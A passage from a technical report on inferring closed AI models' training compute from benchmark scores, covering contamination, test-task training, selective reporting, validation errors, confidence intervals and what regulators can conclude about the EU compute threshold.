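MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH. N is 1 for models released after the 2025 AIME problems became public and 0 for earlier ones. A positive γ would mean that later models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict, as they would if the problems had leaked. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible. The test also can't detect leaks of MATH-500, because MATH-500 is older than all the models.

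### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The projects and the original fixes are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports contamination as one of two problems with the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three models reproduced exact details of some tasks or their fixes.

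OpenAI didn't say how many tasks each model had memorized, so the effect on scores is unknown. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, some of which require details missing from the task description. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so memorization could have produced a gain as large as those six months of apparent progress.

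Some tests also reject correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that had never seen those tasks would therefore probably score at most about 84%. A score of 80.9% is so close to that ceiling that it provides very little information about training compute.

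OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch AI still lists it as part of its capabilities index.

### Training on the test task

Training on similar material may affect scores more than leaked questions do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and known training compute. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to describe adding instruction data to pretraining. They then fitted:

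score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the log compute at which scores start to rise above it, and α is the slope beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. With a slope of 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, a curve fitted to the older models would overestimate the newer ones' compute by a factor of 2.6 on MMLU and 13 on GSM8K. With a slope of 12, the factors would be 3.8 and 38.

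The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' advantage disappeared.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models created a gap much like the original one. In the second, the researchers tested models on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in two formats. Newer models had a large advantage when the possible answers were listed as lettered options, but no significant advantage when the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the same answers. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests rather than memorised these ones.

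Compute still made a difference after equal fine-tuning, and it predicted scores better than before, so the fine-tuning had not hidden real differences by bringing every model up to the same level. Among the older models, compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main reason some model families seem to use compute more efficiently than others.

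It may also account for much of what looks like algorithmic progress. After the adjustment, the best scores for a given amount of compute had improved only a sixth as much since November 2023. Rates of progress measured from benchmark scores already include this effect, so an estimator who uses such a rate to correct for release date would count the effect twice by also subtracting the 7 or 19 points.

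### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on its rating scale.

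Publishing only the best version's result can inflate a percentage score too. If ten equally good versions of a model have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will be about 4.6 points above the average. If scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, publishing only the best score would multiply the compute estimate by 2.4.

There is little sign of this on GPQA Diamond. In Epoch AI's comparison of eight models, the developers' scores were on average only 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's own, which corresponds to a factor of 1.2. Developers can also leave out benchmarks on which a model did badly. Taking the median over benchmarks doesn't correct for this, because the low scores are missing.

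### Remedies and what they cost

Running the tests independently deals with selective reporting and costs little more than the fee for using the model. It also allows every model to be tested with the same set-up, whereas Ho and colleagues say that scores collected from elsewhere generally come from different set-ups. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks in its index itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which include MMLU and GSM8K. Independent testing does not correct for contamination, though, because a model that has memorised the questions will score just as well whoever runs the test.

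Fresh questions deal with leaks, but they leave the estimator with less data. Every calibration model has to take the new test, since older scores can't be used. New tests are also often short. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that models did substantially worse on the 2025 AIME than on earlier AIME problems, but the new exam has only 30 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is about 9 points, enough to change a compute estimate by a factor of almost 6 at a slope of 12. GSM1k is large enough to keep that error below 1.5 points, but Zhang and colleagues needed 2,108 draft problems and three rounds of review to produce it. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer, so even private questions don't stay entirely private.

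Paraphrasing an existing test is cheaper and works on closed models, because it needs only their answers. The smallest inflation that Xiao and Cheng could reliably detect was 3.4 to 5.0 points, depending on the benchmark. If scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, undetected inflation of that size could make a compute estimate 1.9 to 2.6 times too high. The method also misses models trained on paraphrases, unless the tester adds newly written questions.

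Equal task training would help most, since it makes scores depend more closely on compute. But it changes the model's parameters, which outsiders can't do with a closed model unless the developer sells fine-tuning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for a separate training set by using one benchmark example and then reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, but the model still has to be trainable. Equal task training also takes a lot of compute; Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 400 for testing. Fine-tuning only the calibration models would make the compute estimate worse, because it would raise their scores and not the closed model's.

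The easiest remedy is to drop any benchmark whose compute estimate is far from the others. Like the median, this helps with a leak that affects one test, but not with training that improves a model on every multiple-choice test. Dropping only suspiciously high results also introduces a bias. With five estimates from uncontaminated benchmarks that vary by half an order of magnitude, always dropping the highest lowers the median by a factor of about 1.3. A rule set in advance that treats high and low outliers alike avoids this bias, but leaves fewer benchmarks to average over.

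## How accurate the estimates are and how wide the intervals become

Outsiders can't check a compute estimate for a closed model against the true figure. The closest substitute is leave-one-out cross-validation, which means hiding one model's known compute, estimating it from the other models, and comparing the two figures. Epoch AI published a small test of this kind, apparently the only one for estimates of training compute.

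### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI first hid four models one at a time. It then hid three sizes of Llama 3 together, so that none could be used to estimate the others.

| Hidden model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6× too high |
| Qwen2 72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1× too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9× too high |
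| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5× too low |
| Llama 8B (family hidden) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1× too low |
| Llama 70B (family hidden) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2× too high |
| Llama 405B (family hidden) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2× too high |

On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI describes such estimates as "fairly speculative" but still useful.

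The estimates are better than guessing. An analyst who ignored the scores and gave each of these six models the average log compute of the other five would be off by a factor of 5.6 on average.

Five of the seven estimates are too high, and the typical (geometric mean) estimate is 1.4 times the true value. This is only weak evidence of a bias, because a fair coin lands heads at least five times in seven tosses 23% of the time.

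The test that hides the whole Llama family is the most realistic, since a closed model's relatives are usually closed too. The method ranked the three Llama sizes correctly by compute but got the ratios between them wrong. The 70B model took about 9 times as much compute as the 8B model, but the estimates imply 57 times. The 405B model took six times as much as the 70B model, but the estimates imply 2.3 times.

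Seven errors are also too few to establish the size of the typical error. Their root mean square (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.36 in log10 units. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the long-run value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.65. At the low end, 90% of estimates would be within a factor of 2.6 of the truth, and at the high end within a factor of 12. The errors aren't fully independent, because the 405B model appears twice and each model's estimate depends partly on the others.

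### What hiding known models can't test

All six models are open-weight, and they come from only three developers. If developers of closed models use compute more efficiently or post-train their models differently, the test can't detect the resulting error.

The table also has no model as inefficient as Nemotron-4 340B. If Nemotron matched DeepSeek-V2 on other benchmarks as it did on GPQA Diamond, the method would give it roughly DeepSeek-V2's estimate of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of Nemotron's true training compute.

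Cross-validation can understate the error in these estimates. In testing parameter estimates, Li left out open models that refused too many questions or that post-training had degraded, so the reported errors don't cover such models, and a closed model could easily be one.

All the models in Epoch AI's test came out in 2024, so it is weak evidence of the errors to expect for a closed model from 2026. The test also excludes reasoning models.

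The test provides little evidence about models with more compute than any in the calibration set. Llama 3.1 405B is the only hidden model above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took about twelve times as much compute as that model.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) examines how far a score-compute curve can be extended when predicting score from compute, which is easier than the reverse. Prediction errors fell as the researchers added larger models to the fit, then levelled off once it included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. This is encouraging because the largest closed models are probably not much further than that from the largest open ones. However, a formula based on parameters and tokens fitted the full range of models more closely but still made comparatively large errors on the largest.

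### From scatter to an interval

An analyst can also work out the width of the interval from the curve itself, by dividing the scatter in scores, s, by the slope, k:

standard deviation of log10 C ≈ s / k

If the errors are normally distributed, 90% of them are within 1.645 standard deviations of zero. The 90% range then extends by a factor of 10^(1.645 × s/k) in either direction. The table uses the slope of 12 points that Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond.

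| Scatter in scores (s) | Standard deviation of log10 C | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 0.21 | 2.2× either way |
| 5 points | 0.42 | 4.8× either way |
| 8 points | 0.67 | 12× either way |
| 12 points | 1.00 | 44× either way |

The 2.5 points in the top row are a typical standard error for one model's score on GPQA Diamond, and they cover only test noise. Models trained with the same compute also differ in ability, so the total scatter around the curve is larger. Eight points is an illustrative value for that total.

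Running the test more carefully would therefore help little. If test noise contributes 2.5 points to the 8-point scatter, removing it completely would still leave a scatter of 7.6 points, because variances subtract (8² − 2.5² ≈ 7.6²). The 90% range would shrink only from 12× to 11×.

Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold efficiency gap on MMLU-Pro between the 10th and 90th percentiles of models from the same developer, which suggests that 8 points is realistic. Those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so the standard deviation is log10(41)/2.56 = 0.63, which gives a 90% range of 11× either way. The 186-fold gap on MATH Level 5 gives a standard deviation of 0.89, or a range of 29× either way.

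Those ranges assume that the analyst knows how efficient the developer is. For a closed model the analyst doesn't, so estimates from a single benchmark should be somewhat less accurate. Epoch AI's errors were smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.36, probably because it took the median over several benchmarks and removed the least efficient models from the calibration set.

So far the calculation has treated the fitted line as exact. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014), in *investr*, which introduces software for reading fitted curves backwards, give a standard error that allows for uncertainty in the line:

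SE(log10 C) = (s/k) × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here n is the number of calibration models, x̄ is their average log10 compute, and x₀ is the estimate for the closed model. Sxx is the sum of the calibration models' squared distances from x̄, so it measures how spread out they are. The 1 under the root represents the closed model's own scatter around the line, and 1/n represents the uncertainty in the line's height. The last term represents the uncertainty in the line's slope, which matters more the farther x₀ is from x̄.

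With 14 calibration models whose log10 compute has a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum of squared deviations from the mean (Sxx) is 3.5. If scores rise 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a scatter of 8 points, the 90% range for a closed model with average compute extends a factor of 14 either side of the estimate. That factor grows to 19 for a model with ten times the average compute and to 43 for a model with a hundred times the average.

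### Near the ceiling

On an S-curve, the slope depends on the score. If p is the share of the usable range, from guessing to a perfect score, that a model has covered, then:

slope = 4p(1 − p) × slope at the midpoint

At 95% of the usable range, which is a score of about 96% on GPQA Diamond, the slope is about a fifth of its midpoint value (4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19). The table shows the 90% range that a standard error of 2.5 points alone would produce on the illustrative S-curve used earlier.

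| Share of usable range | Score | Points per tenfold increase | Range below the estimate | Range above the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 13.1 | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| 80% | 85% | 8.4 | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| 90% | 92.5% | 4.7 | 5.2× | 17× |
| 95% | 96.25% | 2.5 | 14× | no limit |

The range becomes lopsided because the curve flattens near the top. In the last row, a score 4.1 points higher would be above 100%, so the curve gives no compute value for it. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban warn that symmetric intervals can be unrealistic for curves that level off like this.

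The last row overstates test noise, because scores vary less when a model gets nearly everything right. On 198 questions, the score of a model expected to get 96.25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With that error the range is finite, but it still runs from one-fifth of the estimate to 21 times the estimate.

### When the interval has no end

An interval can also be infinite on a benchmark that is far from saturated. The estimate of log10 C is (score − a)/k, where k is the fitted slope. If the data are compatible with a slope of zero, this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

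Fieller's theorem gives a confidence interval that handles this correctly. For each candidate value x of log10 C, calculate:

T = (score − a − kx) / SE(score − a − kx)

T is the distance between the observed score and the score that the fitted line predicts at training compute x, measured in standard errors. The interval contains every x for which T is small enough to be due to chance at the chosen confidence level. On a graph, the interval is the range where a horizontal line at the closed model's score lies inside the prediction band around the fitted line. If the fitted line is nearly flat, the horizontal line may never leave the band.

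According to Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, an ordinary finite interval requires a denominator that differs significantly from zero at the chosen level. The denominator here is the slope of benchmark score on compute, and the 11 well-documented models used earlier to compare classical and inverse calibration are a borderline case. Their slope on GPQA Diamond is 7.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 3.5. The 90% interval for the slope (1.0 to 13.7) excludes zero, but the 95% interval (−0.5 to 15.2) includes it.

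The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 56%, are:

| Confidence level | Usual symmetric interval (FLOP) | Fieller's interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^29 | 2.2 × 10^25 to more than 10^42 |
| 95% | 7.6 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^29 | above 1.2 × 10^25, with no upper limit |

(Strictly, the 95% set also includes an absurd region far below one FLOP, because the data can't quite rule out a line that slopes downwards.)

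Fieller's interval gives no useful upper limit on Claude's training compute, but its lower end implies that Claude is unlikely to have been trained with much less than 10^25 FLOP, if the 11 models are a fair comparison. The symmetric interval makes the upper limit look more certain than it is and sets the lower limit too low.

Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. The theorem applies to the symmetric interval and to the standard bootstrap, which refits the curve to many random resamples of the calibration models. Both work well when the slope is many standard errors from zero, but this is rarely true with a dozen models from different developers.

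Reporting only the benchmarks that give finite intervals causes a similar problem. Fieller's method achieves 90% coverage partly because its infinite intervals always contain the true value. If an analyst discards those, the remaining intervals can contain the true value much less than 90% of the time.

Calculating a finite range requires information from outside the 11 models. If the analyst assumes that the slope is exactly 12, the same models give an estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude, with a 90% range from 1.3 × 10^25 to 8.8 × 10^26. This range includes Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25. However, the range is only as reliable as the assumed slope, and treating the slope as exact makes the range too narrow.

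### Why more benchmarks help only so far

Averaging estimates from n benchmarks reduces the variance by less than a factor of n, because some errors, such as those caused by an unusually efficient developer, are common to all the benchmarks. If the errors were independent, each with variance σ², the mean would have variance σ²/n.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two benchmarks. The variance of the sum has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

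variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

More benchmarks shrink the second part but leave ρσ² untouched. The table below starts from the single-benchmark range of 12× either way.

| Number of benchmarks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12× | 12× | 12× |
| 5 | 3.1× | 5.3× | 8.0× |
| 20 | 1.8× | 4.3× | 7.3× |
| Unlimited | 1× | 4.0× | 7.1× |

If the benchmarks' errors have a correlation of 0.3, five benchmarks give most of the possible improvement, and even an unlimited number would be only as accurate as about three independent ones. The median behaves much like the mean here, but it is safer when slopes are poorly known. A ratio whose denominator could be zero can have extreme errors, and Franz explains that in one standard case, averaging many independent values of such a ratio is no better than using one.

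Nobody seems to have measured ρ for compute estimates directly, but Epoch AI's test allows a rough guess. A standard deviation of 0.67 for one benchmark and 0.36 for the combined estimate would imply that at most about 30% of the variance is common to all benchmarks. The figures come from different sets of models, so the true share could be quite different. It is probably larger for closed models, since their developers' efficiency adds an error that every benchmark shares.

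Errors also correlate between models from the same developer, so comparing two of them cancels the part of the error that comes from the company's efficiency. In the full sample of Mertens and colleagues, company effects explain less than a fifth of the variation in scores, while 47% is specific to individual models. If errors in compute divide in about the same way, the compute ratio between two models from one company is slightly more uncertain than either estimate on its own. A claim that a closed model used three times as much compute as its predecessor would then need just as wide an interval as a claim about the model's total compute.

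### An illustrative error budget

The separate errors can now be added up for a closed model that is newer than its calibration set. The following budget is illustrative, because both inputs are rough. It combines the fit error from Epoch AI's test with uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve. For a model one year newer:

1. Epoch AI's range implies that about 95% of errors are within a factor of 5. Since log10(5) is 0.70 and 95% of normally distributed errors are within 1.96 standard deviations, the fit error has a standard deviation of 0.36, which is also the root mean square of the seven errors.
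2. Suppose that the compute needed for a given score falls between 3-fold and 16-fold a year, which covers most of the central rates in the section on algorithmic progress. In log10 units, that is 0.48 to 1.20. The midpoint is 0.84, so the estimate moves down by a factor of about 7. Treating the limits as a 90% range gives a standard deviation of 0.22.
3. Independent errors combine as √(0.36² + 0.22²) = 0.42.
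4. The 90% range is 10^(1.645 × 0.42), or about 5× either way.

For a model two years newer, the correction doubles to 1.68, or a factor of about 48. Its standard deviation also doubles, to 0.44, because the same error in the annual rate applies to both years. The combined standard deviation is 0.57, which gives a range of about 9× either way.

The table applies the budget to a score-equivalent compute of 10^26 FLOP.

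| Years newer than the calibration set | Estimate moves down by | 90% range | Corrected estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 3.9× either way | 1.0 × 10^26 (2.6 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^26) |
| 0.5 | 2.6× | 4.2× either way | 3.8 × 10^25 (9.1 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^26) |
| 1 | 7× | 5× either way | 1.4 × 10^25 (2.9 × 10^24 to 7.1 × 10^25) |
| 2 | 48× | 9× either way | 2.1 × 10^24 (2.4 × 10^23 to 1.8 × 10^25) |

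A range of 5× either way falls between Epoch AI's grades "Confident" and "Likely". The shift in the centre is a bigger concern, because someone who skips the correction for a model two years newer will report 10^26 FLOP, more than five times the top of the corrected range.

In the error budget, fit error accounts for almost three quarters of the variance at one year, so more benchmarks and better-matched models would help most. After about 20 months, the uncertain rate of progress becomes the larger source of error, and newer calibration models matter more.

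The results depend on the assumed inputs. Raising the upper limit on annual progress from 16-fold to the 44-fold found in a rerun of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would lower the one-year estimate by a factor of about 11 instead of 7 and widen its range to 7× either way. The size of the fit error is just as uncertain. The one-year range would be 3.6× if the error's standard deviation is 0.25, and 13× if it is 0.65.

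The budget leaves out differences between the closed model and the open ones in Epoch AI's test. Suppose the closed model's developer could be up to 5 times more or less efficient than the open models' developers, again as a 90% range. That adds a term with a standard deviation of 0.42 and widens the one-year range from 5× to about 10× either way. Reasoning training, distillation and contamination would need their own terms. They mostly push the estimate in one direction, so widening the range equally on both sides would not be enough.

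## Estimates made this way and how they are used

Most published estimates of this kind come from Epoch AI, which adopted the method gradually. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) presented Epoch AI's dataset of 81 models above 10^23 FLOP in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, but they had no compute estimates for Claude 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro. They listed 86 models that might exceed that threshold in a separate table and urged developers to report their compute.

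By early 2025, Epoch AI had imputed the compute of 11 models for a comparison of Chinese and other developers. It left those figures out of its database at first because they were more speculative than most. The table below draws on *Compute-intensive models*, a slightly later copy of the database that includes imputed estimates.

| Model | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
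| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Speculative |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Speculative |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Speculative |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Speculative |
| GLM-4-Plus | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Unknown |
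| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware | Speculative |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | MMLU score, likely training cluster and growth since Mistral Large | Likely |

Epoch AI also gives a figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. It lists GPT-4.5 next to several models with imputed figures and doesn't explain this one separately, so it is unclear whether this figure also came from benchmark scores.

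The largest of the six estimates based only on benchmark scores is 2.4 times the smallest, and the method's average error in Epoch AI's own test was a factor of 2.2. The order of the estimates is therefore weak evidence of which models took more compute to train. If the errors are independent and 95% of them are within a factor of 5, the chance that GPT-4o took more compute than Claude 3 Opus is about 77%. The chance that it took more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only slightly above 50%.

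### Comparing the estimates with other evidence

Epoch AI notes that Claude 3 Opus's training compute is known to be similar to GPT-4's. The imputed figure for Claude 3 Opus is about three quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. This is good agreement, although the GPT-4 estimate is also uncertain.

The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is Dario Amodei's remark that it cost "a few $10M's to train". Converting dollars into FLOP requires some assumptions. Suppose Anthropic used chips like Nvidia's H100, paid the equivalent of $2 per chip-hour and achieved 40% of peak speed:

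1. One chip-hour provides 989 × 10^12 × 3,600 × 0.4 = 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.
2. $10 million pays for 5 million chip-hours, or 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP.
3. The imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore cost about $51 million.

That is compatible with "a few" tens of millions, though at the high end. At $3 per chip-hour, the cost would be $76 million, which fits less well. In explaining its figure for the later Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the imputed estimate is near the top of that range too.

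GPT-4o's size provides a check on its imputed compute estimate. Epoch AI estimated from the model's speed and price that it has around 200 billion parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model of that size would need about 32 trillion training tokens to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B had. If GPT-4o uses only some of its parameters on each token, it would need even more. OpenAI could have trained on that much text, but the figure is another hint that the imputed estimate is somewhat too high.

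Mistral Large 2 is easier to assess because anyone can download it and see that it has 123 billion parameters. If the model uses all of them on every token, Epoch AI's estimate implies about 29 trillion training tokens. If Mistral used 15.6 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, training would have taken only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral has not disclosed the number of tokens, but the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if that number is above 13.6 trillion.

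### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google has not published the size of Gemini 1.0 Ultra or the length of its training run. *Compute-intensive models* describes the training compute estimate of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP as a combination of benchmark comparisons with other models and "guesstimates about the hardware setup". It lists the hardware as 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips.

A critic on an online forum found a discrepancy in the hardware part of Epoch AI's calculation. The text gave a training time of 3 to 6 months, but the code used 1 to 6 months. Using the text's range raised the hardware estimate from 6 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. This increase is consistent with the change in the geometric midpoint of the training time, which rises from 2.4 to 4.2 months, a factor of 1.7.

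The critic also thought the assumed utilisation of 40–60% was too high and cited a press report that Google had gathered 77,000 chips rather than 57,000. The table shows how much these inputs matter, based on the chip's peak speed of 275 × 10^12 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%.

| Training time | 57,000 chips (FLOP) | 77,000 chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
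| 3 months | 4.9 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 months | 6.6 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| 6 months | 9.9 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The critic settled on 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure had reportedly been 9 × 10^25 in February 2024, before it fell to 5 × 10^25.

Including benchmark scores makes the combined estimate less sensitive to mistakes about hardware. If Epoch AI gave the two parts equal weight on a log scale, a hardware estimate of 6 × 10^25 and a combined figure of 5 × 10^25 would imply a benchmark estimate of about 4.2 × 10^25. Raising the hardware estimate to 10^26 would raise the combined figure only to 6.5 × 10^25. However, averaging helps only if the two parts are independent, and they may not be if an analyst who already knows the benchmark estimate finds a matching training time more plausible.

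The disagreement doesn't change the conclusion that Gemini 1.0 Ultra is above 10^25 FLOP, since even one month on the smaller number of chips would exceed that at 40% utilisation. It matters more for measuring how quickly training compute is growing.

### Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP

For its mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI examined every recent release from seven companies with enough hardware, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. To find models from other developers, it looked for benchmark scores that at least matched the lowest score among GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. This search could have missed a large but badly trained model from a little-known developer.

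Eight of the 33 entries have no compute figure, and about half depend at least partly on the model's performance. Inflection AI said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25 FLOP because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, which used 10^25 FLOP. This is weak evidence for including Inflection-2.5 on the list, because a newer model can outperform its predecessor with less compute.

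Epoch AI reasoned in a similar way about video generators, which have no standard benchmarks. Training Meta's Movie Gen took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and people preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2. Epoch AI listed both as probably above 10^25 FLOP, partly because their developers had more computing resources. The same reasoning would have been misleading for image generators. Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards, but its developer probably lacked the resources to use 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI listed no image models.

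The precision labels on the list also need checking. Epoch AI calls its figure of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro "High-precision" because it multiplied parameters by tokens, but *Compute-intensive models* grades the same figure "Speculative". The result is no more precise than its inputs, which are guesses. The parameter count is speculative, and the token count assumes that ByteDance used a tenth of about 500 terabytes of data.

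### The chance of being above the threshold

Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro both have an imputed compute of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but not by much. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed on a log scale, and 95% of them are within a factor of 5, the chance that such a model is really above the threshold is:

1. The standard deviation of the error is log10(5)/1.96 = 0.357.
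2. The estimate is log10(1.6) = 0.204 above the threshold.
3. That is 0.204/0.357 = 0.57 standard deviations, which corresponds to a probability of 72%.

The table repeats the calculation for all six imputed models. The third column assumes that estimates are typically 1.4 times too high, as in Epoch AI's test. The last column assumes that estimates have no bias and that 90% of errors are within a factor of 31, which is the literal meaning of the "Speculative" grade.

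| Model | Errors within 5× | Within 5×, but 1.4× too high | "Speculative" grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72% | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 71% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4-Plus | 94% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 89% | 74% |

Under the assumptions in the second column, one would expect about five of the six models to be above 10^25 FLOP and one to be on the list by mistake. An estimate has to be at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP for us to be 95% sure that the model is above the threshold, and at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for us to be equally sure that it is below. Between those figures, a fifteenfold range, we can't place the model on either side with that confidence.

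These probabilities use only the benchmark estimate, and other information can raise or lower them. Google had ample hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which makes it more likely that Gemini 1.5 Pro is above the threshold. An unknown company with the same scores would be less likely to have used that much compute.

The same uncertainty affects models with estimates below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI identified 22 models that it believed were trained with less than this but could not confidently rule out. A model with an unbiased estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have a 20% chance of being above the threshold. If that were typical of the 22, four or five of them would belong on the list.

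### What a regulator can conclude

An imputed figure is reason enough for a regulator to ask a provider about its training compute, but it would be a poor basis for finding that the provider failed to notify the EU's AI Office. Such a finding would have only a 72% chance of being right. An estimate below the threshold doesn't rule out a duty to notify, either, unless it is far below.

It is easier to tell whether a model exceeded a compute threshold when the threshold is far from the estimate. On the same assumptions, the chance that training Claude 3 Opus took more than 10^26 FLOP is only about 1%, although for GPT-4o it is still 12%.

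A regulator that mainly wants to know how capable a model is doesn't need the compute estimate. The benchmark score is evidence of capability, and converting it into FLOP adds the errors of the fitted curve. Compute is most useful to a regulator as a figure that doesn't depend on test results, and an estimate made from benchmark scores lacks that advantage.

A regulator would also have to decide what counts as one model. Epoch AI doesn't separately count later versions built on a listed model. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A law that counted every released version could cover many more models, even if the compute estimates were the same.

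### Growth trends

Imputed figures are less risky to use for measuring a long trend than for making a claim about a single model. Epoch AI compared Chinese developers with others and found that adding the 11 models with imputed compute made no noticeable difference to the results. It estimated that the training compute of leading language models grew 4.8-fold a year outside China, and 2.9-fold a year in China after late 2021.

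A rough calculation shows why the effect is small. The trend for developers outside China uses 60 models released since 2018. If these were evenly spread over seven years, the 11 imputed models were the latest, and all 11 estimates were 2.2 times too high, correcting them would lower the growth rate only from 4.8-fold to about 4.3-fold a year. The effect would be smaller if some estimates were too high and others too low.

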